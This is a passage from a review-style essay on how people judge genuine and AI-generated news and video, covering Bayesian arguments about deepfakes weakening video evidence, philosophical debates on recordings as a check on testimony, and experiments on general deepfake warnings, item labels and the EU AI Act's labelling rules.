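Levine's theory grew out of research on people talking to one another. Pfänder and Altay had reasons to doubt that it would apply to news, since trust in journalists is low in much of the world and populist leaders attack the press. They used a meta-analysis of 303 results from 67 articles to test whether people err more by believing false news or by doubting true news.

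Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), and 298 of the 303 results showed a difference in that direction. Pfänder and Altay measured whether people lean towards belief or doubt by comparing how far the average ratings fell from the correct ends of the scale. For example, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), people who give true items an average of 0.60 and false items 0.36 are off by 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news, so they are slightly too sceptical. Across all the studies, people were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news by 0.32 standard deviations (0.24 to 0.39).

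Among the 42,074 people for whom Pfänder and Altay had individual answers, about 80% rated true news above false news and 59% erred towards disbelief, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public believes whatever it reads. Whether news suited people's politics affected how much they doubted it, but had no significant effect on how well they told true from false. They showed no clear bias towards belief or disbelief when news suited their own side, but were too sceptical, by about 0.58 standard deviations, when it suited the other side. The content check that Sperber and colleagues describe would produce this pattern, because people would doubt items that clash with their prior beliefs, whether those items are true or false.

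Some of the scepticism is only caution. Someone who rates a true headline "somewhat accurate" adds to the measured error for true news without rejecting the headline. The lean towards scepticism was 0.51 standard deviations on four-point scales, but about 0.22 where people answered yes or no.

The choice of false news matters more, because nearly all the studies took their false items from fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Fact-checkers may favour claims that already look suspect, and some participants may have seen the debunking. Three of the papers instead used headlines collected automatically as US outlets published them and rated soon afterwards by fact-checkers or the researchers. The 10,170 participants in these papers were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. The meta-analysis therefore shows that people are not gullible about fact-checked falsehoods, but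 it does not establish how they treat the false or dubious news that fact-checkers never pick up.

It also offers little evidence about synthetic media. In the tests of AI-made faces, voices and videos described earlier, people accepted genuine items more often than they caught fakes, so they leaned towards answering "real", though only barely in some studies. People may be more sceptical of headlines because a headline is plainly somebody's claim, while a photograph or clip seems to show the thing itself. A warning might then do more harm to belief in headlines, which people already doubt too much, than to belief in footage, which they have been readier to accept.

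### How fakes reduce what a real video is worth

People need some sources that they can trust without much checking, and video has been one of them. In *Seeing is not believing*, the philosopher Don Fallis says that video is often the next best thing to being there. People could trust it partly because faking it took so much time and money, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explained. Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. He built on Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, in which, roughly, a signal carries information about an event to the extent that receiving it changes the event's probability.

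Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the effect easy to see:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(video given event) / P(video given no event)

The prior odds are how likely the event seemed before the viewer saw the video, and the posterior odds are how likely it should seem afterwards. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the chance that such a video would reach her if the event had happened, divided by the chance that it would reach her if the event had not happened.

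Suppose the top line is 0.5, since people often fail to film things. When faking is hard, the bottom line might be 0.001, which gives a ratio of 500. If cheap tools raise the bottom line to 0.05, the ratio drops to 10. A genuine video is then a fiftieth as strong as evidence, even though it looks the same and the event is as likely as ever to produce one. The table shows the effect for events that were more or less likely to begin with.

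| Probability before the video | After a video with ratio 500 | After a video with ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 10% | 98% | 53% |
| 1% | 83% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 1% |

The possibility of fakery does little to weaken footage as evidence of an event that was as likely as not. It mainly weakens footage of things the viewer would not otherwise have believed, such as a crime by a respected official, and this is where people need video most. Doubting such footage more than before can be rational, but an experimenter who scored viewers on a genuine clip of an unlikely event would mark that reasonable doubt as an error.

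The argument is sound, but its result depends heavily on the ratio's denominator, which is the chance that this particular video would have reached the viewer by this route if the event had not happened. That chance is easy to confuse with the share of all videos that are fake, and Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed content is fake is of little help in judging it. It depends partly on motive, since far more people have a reason to fake a video of a candidate taking a bribe than one of a parish council meeting. It also depends on the source. A video from a newspaper's own camera crew may still deserve a ratio near 500 when one from an unknown account deserves 10 or less.

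Fakes also reduce the value of video as evidence whether or not anyone knows about them, whereas a warning changes only what people believe. If the true ratio has fallen to 10 and a viewer still assumes 500, a warning brings her closer to the truth. If she applies the same warning to the newspaper's footage, she thinks something is 9% likely when she should think it 83% likely. A general warning doesn't specify a source, so it is liable to cause this error even when everything in it is correct.

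Additional recordings can make up for the loss. If three independent videos each have a ratio of 10, their combined ratio is 1,000, twice what one video used to have. But Regina Rini, another philosopher, points out that a forger with the right software can produce a second recording to back up the first. If one forger made all three videos, the second and third add almost no evidence, so viewers need some assurance that the recordings came from different people.

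Fakes may also do harm that no test of accuracy could detect. *Real Fakes* argues that they can interfere with knowledge even when they leave true beliefs intact. A viewer might come across the one genuine clip among many convincing fakes and believe it. Her belief would be true, but she would have believed the fakes just as readily, so many philosophers would hesitate to say that she knows what happened.

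### Recordings as a check on what people say

Fallis's argument concerns what viewers learn from the videos they watch. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues more broadly that recordings help keep ordinary speech honest, sometimes by correcting the record. In 1974 President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. Then a tape from his own office showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

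Rini thinks recordings matter even more when nobody plays them. A person describing a public event knows that someone may have filmed it, which gives her a reason to be careful and truthful even if she is neither by nature. In 2017, Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his talks with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. He then produced none, and many observers took Comey's side. Rini suggests that Comey had good reason to tell the truth because he could not rule out that such tapes existed.

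Her claim adds an outside check on speakers, which the dispute between Michaelian and Sperber lacked. If listeners cannot spot lies from a speaker's manner, vigilance can keep speakers honest only through such a check, and recordings are a powerful one. Rini argues that recordings can serve as a check because they work more like perception than like testimony. Sperber's team similarly distinguishes telling from showing. If I say I have a seashell in my pocket, you rely on my word, but if I show it to you, you rely on your eyes.

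Rini worries most that increasingly savvy viewers will come to distrust all recordings by reflex. She expects this to happen through repeated public disputes in which someone caught on tape claims the recording is a deepfake, experts disagree, and opinion splits along party lines. After enough of these, a recording, like a painting, would be only as trustworthy as the reputation of whoever supplied it. Recordings could no longer settle disputes between witnesses, who would have less reason to tell the truth.

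Rini calls her predictions speculative, and the weakest part of her argument is her view of how much honesty depends on recording. She suspects that false testimony has declined significantly since recording became widespread, but offers no measurements. People relied on one another's word long before the earliest known sound recording, from 1857, and the oldest surviving film, from 1888. Her own cases also show that casting doubt on a recording does not always work. When Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese finance official, faced a reporter's recording of him in 2018, he said he could not tell whether the voice was his, but he still had to resign.

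Recordings can deter lying even if people don't believe all of them. A liar's risk of exposure depends on the chance that someone recorded the event, multiplied by the chance that others accept the recording. If the spread of phones doubled the first chance while deepfakes halved the second, the risk would stay the same. Rini is right that distrust of video could spread to distrust of speech, but a moderate rise in doubt would not necessarily have that effect.

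### What trust in video rested on before deepfakes

Critics of Rini deny that people ever trusted recordings simply because they looked real. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) reports Harris's 2021 reply that viewers can rank the sources of videos by reliability. A viewer who trusts one broadcaster and ignores another can keep learning from video however many fakes circulate. Habgood-Coote adds that Rini could call this a concession, because a video that needs a trustworthy source has already become a kind of testimony.

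It may not matter much if video has come to count only as testimony. Habgood-Coote also suggests, again pointing to Harris, that different sources of testimony may be able to check one another without a firmer foundation. Three witnesses who have never met can expose a fourth as a liar without a recording. Video could still help in this way, as long as some of its sources were independent and had a good track record.

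Habgood-Coote argues that people who learn from recordings rely on a whole social practice. He compares a camera to a thermometer, which is only as dependable as the people who design, maintain and use it. Following the philosopher Dominic Lopes, he argues that people still trust news photographs despite digital editing because the profession punishes manipulation as misconduct. On this view, deepfakes break the rules of the practice, as misleading edits and false captions already did. They make video less reliable but don't turn it into a different kind of evidence.

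Habgood-Coote supports this with a history of faked photographs. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph's accuracy from then on. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, made by posing actors and pasting on the heads of real Communards. Altering photographs was routine in the illustrated press of the 1880s, and film-makers later used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War. Journalists turned "fake" into a term of abuse during the 1890s, and news photographers then built a professional identity around not faking. Habgood-Coote argues that if widespread manipulation were enough to make recordings worthless, nobody could have learned anything from them in the past either.

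This last step supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Even if press photographs of the 1880s deserved little trust, it doesn't follow that all recordings do. A change of degree can also be large, as the fall from 500 to 10 was. Part of his reassurance is also out of date. He described the 2022 deepfakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin as not remotely believable, and stressed how much skill a good fake required. By 2026, the viewers in Shykula's study could not tell some generated clips from genuine ones.

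His history is more persuasive about where trust comes from. News photography recovered because editors and photographers enforced rules against faking, so readers did not have to become experts in retouching. That took decades and depended on publishers who had something to lose. Viewers today can still rely on such rules when a newsroom has filmed or checked the footage. But when a clip comes from an account they have never heard of, nobody has enforced any rules for them, and Fallis's argument applies almost in full.

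## General warnings that AI fakes exist

Much of the news about deepfakes consists of warnings. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, searched five popular US news sites in March 2021 and found about 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes. About 62.5% also contained a word such as "threat", "danger" or "risk". Reading that deepfakes are dangerous doesn't teach anyone to recognise one, so if Sperber, Michaelian and Levine are right, such articles should do little to improve sensitivity. Experiments on general warnings mostly support this, but their results differ more on how much suspicion a warning adds.

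### Doubt about real politicians

Ternovski's team ran two online experiments in the US in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the original recording, and half saw a deepfake in which software had covered the actor's face with one generated from other footage of the same actor. Some people in each group also read a notice above the video saying that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people "appear to say things they've never said".

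Participants rated how far they agreed that a computer had doctored or faked the video, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The notice raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording, but the difference between these increases was not significant. Participants could not tell the two versions apart with or without the notice.

Some people moved from doubt to disbelief. Among those who watched the deepfake, the share who agreed that it was a deepfake rose from 24.2% to 35.4%, and the share who disagreed fell from 43.7% to 25.7%. The rest neither agreed nor disagreed.

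The other experiment used only a genuine video, from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney promised to protect "a woman's right to choose", an unusual position for a Republican. The 1,925 participants all knew that he was a Republican. Here the notice raised the average by 0.26 points and the share who called the video a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points, even though the video showed him supporting it.

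The results are solid in some respects. The team assigned the notice at random, registered its plans in advance and found an effect in the same direction with two very different speakers. In the essential-oils experiment, 4.9% of people who saw the real video without a notice dropped out, against 1.8% of everyone else, so the team calculated the results under worst-case assumptions about the missing people. The effect remained.

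However, the results are hard to apply to ordinary news about deepfakes because the notice appeared directly above the clip. A viewer may reasonably suspect that someone put it there because of that clip. The notice therefore works partly as a label for that specific clip, and is misleading when the clip is genuine. The main question also repeated the term "Deep Fake" from the notice. When Ternovski and colleagues measured belief in other ways, they found similar but smaller effects.

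Both clips also gave viewers some reason for doubt. One showed an actor pretending to be a politician with an extreme policy, and the other showed a real politician saying something unexpected. As the likelihood ratios in the previous section showed, it can be reasonable to doubt surprising footage a little more after learning that good fakes exist. Neither experiment included a politician saying something routine, so neither shows whether the notice would have made people doubt that too.

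Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that a general warning did not make people more likely to call a video a deepfake, but did make them less inclined to believe that the person shown confessing in it was guilty.

### Telling viewers to look for a fake

Someone told that a fake is present has more reason to look for it than someone who has only heard that fakes exist. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested viewers given this stronger warning and viewers given none. UK residents first watched a one-minute interview with the actor Tom Cruise to get used to his face and voice, then five short clips of him. One group saw only genuine clips. Another saw four of the same clips and a high-quality deepfake by the visual effects artist Chris Ume. The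 researchers then asked both groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary.

Of the viewers who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said they had noticed something odd, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine clips. In both groups, the clip people most often found odd was genuine. There was therefore no sign that unprompted viewers noticed the fake more often than they imagined problems in genuine clips.

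A third group of 365 people learned beforehand what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five clips was one. Afterwards, 21.6% of them picked out the deepfake and nothing else. They could name as many clips as they liked, and 45% named several, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 20% expected from picking one clip at random. Among those who named only one, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice what guessing would produce.

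The 21.6% counts only people who judged all five clips correctly, which is a demanding standard. Lewis and colleagues calculate that someone who was right about 65% of individual clips, whether genuine or fake, would get all five right 11.6% of the time. The warned viewers had some ability to find the deepfake, but nearly four in five of them judged at least one genuine clip to be fake.

The experiment cannot establish that the warning caused those accusations. The unwarned groups answered a different question, so we don't know how many genuine clips they would have called deepfakes if asked. The phrase "at least one" could also lead people to look for more than one.

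Among people in the same data who saw only genuine clips, those who had already heard of deepfakes were 14.4 percentage points more likely to report something odd. People who had heard of deepfakes were not significantly better at noticing one when it was present. The correlation between awareness and suspicion may mean that awareness made people more suspicious, or that people who are suspicious by nature pay more attention to news about deepfakes.

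Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments for *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, and in one they never mentioned fakes to participants. They gave 200 people a mix of real and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, as transcripts, sound recordings or videos, and asked only what came to mind. Everyone also saw one obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses change shape. A randomly chosen group saw it first, as a wordless general warning, and the rest saw it last.

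Seeing the glaring deepfake first raised the share of fabricated speeches that people voiced suspicion of by 7.4 percentage points (p = 0.057) and the share of real ones by 6.3 points (p = 0.001). Only the rise for real speeches was statistically significant, but the two estimates are similar, so the demonstration probably made people readier to suspect both kinds. People seldom suspected real speeches, so a rise of 6.3 points is large. They voiced suspicion of 4.8% of the transcripts, 6% of the videos with sound and 8.6% of the sound recordings.

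Groh's results also hint that putting people on alert can help. In another of the experiments, participants had to say whether each video was fabricated. They caught 72% of the deepfakes with computer-generated voices and wrongly called 14% of the real speeches fabricated. When people only commented on videos from the same collection, they expressed suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfakes and 6% of the real speeches. Their ability to tell deepfakes from real speeches (d′) was about 1.1, compared with about 1.7 for people who had to judge.

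Most of that difference in answers comes from people's threshold for calling something fake. Part of the apparent gain in sensitivity may come from the method, because the two experiments had different participants and a viewer who noticed an odd voice might still have commented on the politics instead. But these deepfakes had flaws that people could often see or hear. In such cases, a prompt to consider authenticity may well lead people to use skills they already have, which is the only way a general warning could sharpen judgement.

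### How common people think fakes are

Warnings often include a claim about how common fakes are, such as Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed content is fake. An accurate claim could be useful, because people should be more willing to judge content fake when fakes are more common.

Groh and colleagues tested whether people adjust to the number of fakes they see. They had 1,006 participants judge 20 political speeches each. Some participants got 4 fabricated speeches and others 16, and nobody learned the proportion or received feedback until the end. The proportion of fakes had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy.

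The share of fabricated speeches did affect which errors people made. Participants who saw mostly fabricated speeches accepted 7.2 percentage points more of the real ones and caught 5.8 points fewer of the fabricated ones. They were therefore less inclined to say "fake" when fakes were common, whereas viewers who adjusted to the base rate would have been more inclined to say it.

In a preprint of the same paper, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) suggest that people hesitate to call speeches fake because they do not expect so many fakes. People may also assume that a test is roughly balanced and try to give each answer about equally often, which would lead them to miss fakes when there are 16 and to call real speeches fake when there are only 4.

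Either way, people did not work out the base rate from the speeches. This suggests that a test full of fakes may not by itself make participants more suspicious, at least when they get no feedback. It also suggests that experience may do little to correct a mistaken belief about how common fakes are. People scrolling through a feed rarely find out which items were fake, so someone who has heard that half of it is fake could go on believing that for a long time. Groh's team did not test this, since it never varied what people heard about the base rate.

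### Warnings that come before the news

Tulin and colleagues separated the warning from the items people judged, which is closer to how people usually learn about AI fakes. In November 2023 they recruited 897 Canadian adults, matched to the population by age, gender and education. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video of someone using the same tools to make a poem and picture about a car made of potatoes. A third group saw no video. Neither video gave advice on spotting fakes.

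All participants then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had ever happened. Those who saw the disinformation video had 1.16 times the odds of answering "fake" compared with people who saw no video (p = 0.019). Since about half of all answers were "fake", this is a rise of roughly 4 percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between genuine and AI-made news (p = 0.819).

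The disinformation video did not detectably improve sensitivity. Average d′ was 0.14 in the group that watched it and 0.12 in the group without a video. Based on the published confidence intervals, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of about 0.2, which rules out a large improvement but not a small one. People could barely tell these items apart even without the video, so they had little existing skill for it to improve.

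*Echoes of Doubt: Exposure to Information About Generative AI Decreases Believability of News* provides weaker evidence of added distrust than its title implies. The average of c, the direct measure of bias, was −0.07 without a video, −0.19 after the art video and −0.22 after the disinformation video. All three averages lean towards "fake", and their order is consistent with the videos raising suspicion, but the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.117).

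The two tests give different results partly because the analysis of odds treated each of more than 7,000 answers as a separate observation, although each person gave eight. Some people lean towards "fake" on every item, so eight answers from one person provide less information than eight from different people. Ignoring this makes a result look more certain than it is. The test of c avoided this problem by using one score per person. A small rise in suspicion is still the best estimate, but the data are also compatible with almost no rise.

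The art video makes the result harder to interpret because it raised the odds of a "fake" answer by a factor of 1.11, which was not significantly different from either no effect (p = 0.183) or the effect of the disinformation video (p = 0.657). Perhaps seeing what the tools can do raises doubt even when nobody mentions deception. Asked for comments, most viewers of the disinformation video said they felt scared and did not know "what to believe anymore". Most viewers of the art video were unconcerned, though a few also called it scary.

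There is more experimental evidence on misinformation in general. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong in 2022. Each participant outside the control group saw two Facebook-style posts. Some posts corrected a false claim, some gave tips for spotting fake news, and some were news coverage of the misinformation problem. The news coverage is the closest to a general warning.

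The team also wrote three alternatives that it hoped would do less harm. The first corrected the claim without dwelling on who had made it, the second gave tips for spotting biased reporting, and the third reported on misinformation but added that people seldom come across it. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones on a four-point scale. The table shows only statistically significant changes in average rating compared with the control group.

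| Posts | US, false claims | US, true claims | Poland, false claims | Poland, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | not significant |
| Alternative: fact-check of the claim itself | −0.37 | not significant | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Alternative: tips for spotting bias | not significant | −0.10 | not significant | −0.16 |
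| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | not significant | −0.13 |
| Alternative: coverage adding that it is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 | not significant | −0.14 |

The effects of the news coverage fit the distrust prediction well. In the US, it lowered belief in true and false claims by about the same amount. In Poland, it lowered belief in true claims but had no clear effect on belief in false ones, and people became worse at telling them apart. By contrast, both kinds of fact-check made people in the US better at telling true claims from false ones.

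In almost every comparison, the alternatives did not differ significantly from the posts they were meant to improve on. Adding that misinformation is rare did not protect belief in true claims in either country. A more emphatic reassurance might still work, because the differences in wording were subtle and more than a third of participants failed a question that checked whether they had taken in the message.

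Hoes and colleagues state their conclusion more broadly than their results allow. Ordinary tips for spotting fake news did not significantly lower belief in true claims in the US or Poland, and no intervention had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. But with only three true claims per person, small drops could have gone undetected. Most of the posts had no effect on trust in institutions such as journalism, science and government, even where they lowered belief in true claims.

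*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) used many more genuine items. Its 1,012 US participants rated 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false headlines with AI-made pictures, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Some first read general advice adapted from Facebook, such as to be sceptical, notice strong emotions and check whether images are authentic.

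People who got the advice rated the false headlines 0.51 points lower and the real ones 0.48 points lower than people who got none. Median d′ was 0.30 with the advice and 0.25 without it, which was not a significant difference. The advice also hardly changed the median time spent on each headline, which was 10.5 seconds with it and 10.3 without. Examining the pictures more closely should have taken longer, so the advice seems instead to have made people more reluctant to believe any headline. Tips about particular flaws in AI images did slow people down and raise d′, to 0.40, but they lowered belief in real headlines just as much.

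The pattern extends beyond politics and pictures to medical news, as *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News Among U.S. Adults* found.

### Why some studies find harm and others find little

These experiments used different scales, so the figures below are in standard deviations to make them easier to compare. The figures for Ternovski and Guo are as published. Those for Hoes and Tulin are rough conversions from the published results, and the Tulin figure covers all the news items combined.

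| Study | Warning | Fall in belief, fake or false items | Fall in belief, genuine or true items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovski and colleagues, essential oils | Notice above the video | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ternovski and colleagues, Romney | Notice above the video | not tested | 0.2 |
| Guo and colleagues | General tips | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Hoes and colleagues, US | News coverage of misinformation | 0.17 | 0.18 |
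| Tulin and colleagues | Video on AI disinformation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect of general warnings varies about sixfold in size, but wherever researchers tested both genuine and fake items, belief in the genuine ones fell about as much as belief in the fakes, or more. This would happen if warnings made people more sceptical of everything they saw, but not if they made people better at detecting fakes.

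When fakes are rare, a warning that lowers belief in fake and genuine items equally will cast doubt on more genuine items than fakes. In Ternovski's experiments, the notice led about 11 in every 100 viewers of the deepfake, and about 10 in every 100 viewers of the genuine Romney video, to call it a deepfake when they otherwise would not have. At those rates, viewers of the invented feed of 1,000 items described earlier would catch 5 or 6 more of the 50 fakes and doubt about 99 more of the 950 genuine items. Few feeds carry a warning above every item, so these figures are a rough upper estimate of the harm. A weaker warning would produce a similar ratio if it reduced both effects in the same proportion.

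The distance between the warning and the item probably explains some of the variation in effect size. Ternovski's notice sat directly above the clip and used the same term as the question that followed. Tulin's participants watched a separate video about a fake Putin story, then judged unrelated news and answered a question about whether events had happened, so they had less reason to think the warning applied to any particular item. But distance doesn't explain all of the variation, because Guo's participants read general advice before rating 40 headlines and still became markedly more sceptical. The advice was explicitly to be sceptical, whereas Tulin's video only showed what the tools could do.

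People's suspicion before any warning may matter too. By late 2023, Tulin's participants already leaned slightly towards "fake" without seeing a video. Someone who has heard a warning many times learns little from hearing it again, so an experiment that finds no effect may be comparing people it warned with people the media had already warned. Warnings could therefore have a weak effect in a recent experiment even if they had a large effect on society over several years. But public suspicion could also have grown for other reasons, such as people's own encounters with fakes.

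Some findings support the idea that awareness sharpens judgement. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Bozkir and colleagues in which telling people to expect synthetic faces improved some measures of their performance. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played examples of fake speech to some of their 529 listeners, whose results then improved slightly. Examples do more than a general warning because they give people something to compare a recording with. Gains are also more likely when fakes have perceptible flaws, as the deepfakes in Groh's experiments did, than when people can barely tell the items apart, as in Tulin's.

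It is less certain how long the suspicion lasts. When Hoes's team questioned its US participants again a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared, as truth-default theory would predict once people forget the trigger. A single warning therefore seems fairly harmless, but people meet such warnings repeatedly in daily life. None of these experiments repeated the warning over weeks or months to see whether the doubt built up or people stopped paying attention.

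## Labels and warnings on particular items

Labels on particular items show viewers which ones to doubt, so they don't have to guess as they would after a general warning. Suppose a platform labelled half of the 50 fakes in the invented feed of 1,000 items, and no genuine items. A viewer who trusted the labels would reject 25 fakes and none of the 950 genuine items, even if she had no skill at spotting fakes.

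In experiments, people still rely on videos they have been told are fake, they doubt true claims that come with a labelled picture, and some take the absence of a label as a sign of approval. Platforms also label the wrong items and miss many that should be labelled.

### What European law requires

The European Union now relies heavily on labels. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that machines can detect it. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

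People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose a deepfake by the time the audience first sees or hears it. The hidden mark is not enough, because the audience must be able to notice the label without any special tool. If a work is clearly artistic or satirical, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil it. Professional users must also label AI-made text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken control of it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

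The rules leave large gaps. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media has no duty to label it, and nobody has to label content generated before August 2026. The label also concerns only how the item was made, so a realistic AI picture of a flood may need one even if the flood happened.

### Influence that survives the label

A viewer who learns that a video is fake should stop treating it as evidence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether people do this. In two of their three experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The three versions were a real video of an actor, a deepfake with another actor's face, and a control in which slot machine noise hid the incriminating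 words.

Before watching the video, some participants read a label saying it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. They then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table shows the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 275 participants.

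| Video | Notice | Carter is guilty | Video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words hidden | None | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | General warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Item label | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | General warning | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Item label (wrong) | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The label convinced many people that the deepfake was fake, and it removed about 63% of the video's effect on judgements of guilt. But people who saw the labelled deepfake still thought Carter more likely to be guilty than did people who never heard him confess.

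The general warning lowered belief in Carter's guilt almost as much as the label did, but it did not make people more likely to call the video a deepfake. Belief in the real confession fell too. Researchers who asked only whether the video was fake would have concluded that the warning had no effect. With between 34 and 48 people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the label and the general warning.

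Some of the remaining influence could come from people who did not believe the label, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who did. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the labelled deepfake agreed that it was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of them cited what Carter said to explain their verdict. The third experiment used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eat a burger. Half of the 30 people who accepted the label still relied on her confession.

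This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems. The people counted as believing the label include those who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession is only possibly fake can consistently answer that the speaker may be guilty. Carter was also a character in a story. Participants knew almost nothing else about him and may have taken the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out this explanation.

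A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a label works better when viewers also have reason to distrust the person in the video. It reported two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had seen a local politician at the wheel. The label said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false".

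In the first experiment, the team gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent. British participants trusted the Indian accent more, contrary to the team's expectation, perhaps because they were better at hearing faults in a synthetic voice with a familiar accent. In the second, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Attacking her character lowered belief in Whittaker's guilt but did not make the label more effective. The label reduced belief more when she was introduced as a doctor, probably because there was more belief to remove. Together, the label and the attack removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

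If the video is fake, the woman never accused anyone, so her criminal record is irrelevant. Yet judging by the published test statistics, her reputation still clearly affected people who had seen the label. Either they did not fully accept the label, or they accepted it and still weighed her testimony. Spearing and colleagues suggest a reason for the second possibility, based on research on corrections in general. A correction that removes the only known culprit leaves the event unexplained, and people may prefer a discredited explanation to none. That would also explain why labels work imperfectly in crime stories with one suspect, and it suggests they might work better where viewers have another account of what happened.

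These experiments probably overstate how well labels work on a phone. Spearing's label appeared alone for at least five seconds before the video, whereas a platform's label may be a few small words that people overlook. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought even the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the pictures came from.

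A message can reasonably persuade people even when a label says that AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about policies such as geoengineering and drug imports. Hedrih (2026) reported in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, and that most participants believed the label. Readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, which they can't do with a fabricated confession.

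### True claims with AI labels

A label on a picture can also reduce belief in the story it illustrates. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) measured this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU, with six posts for each combination of real or AI image and true or false claim. One post used an AI image to illustrate the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Another used a real photograph with a false claim about an unknown species in Chernobyl. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

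People seemed to treat the label itself as a sign of falsehood, rather than think harder about whether each claim was true, as the researchers had hoped. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But the published model implies that labels reduced the odds of believing a true claim with an AI image by about a fifth, roughly as much as for a false one. Labels also raised the odds of believing a false claim with a real photograph by about a sixth.

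Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a drop that only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Every group leaned towards judging claims false, and labels did not change how strongly. A general warning tends to increase doubt about all posts, whereas these labels increased doubt about posts with AI images and reduced it for posts with real photographs.

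How much harm this would do on a real platform depends on how often AI images accompany true claims. In the experiment, half of them did. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they took misleading posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. Doubting the claim as well as the image is a reasonable rule of thumb where realistic AI images mostly illustrate false claims, but it will become less reliable if newspapers start using AI illustrations for ordinary stories.

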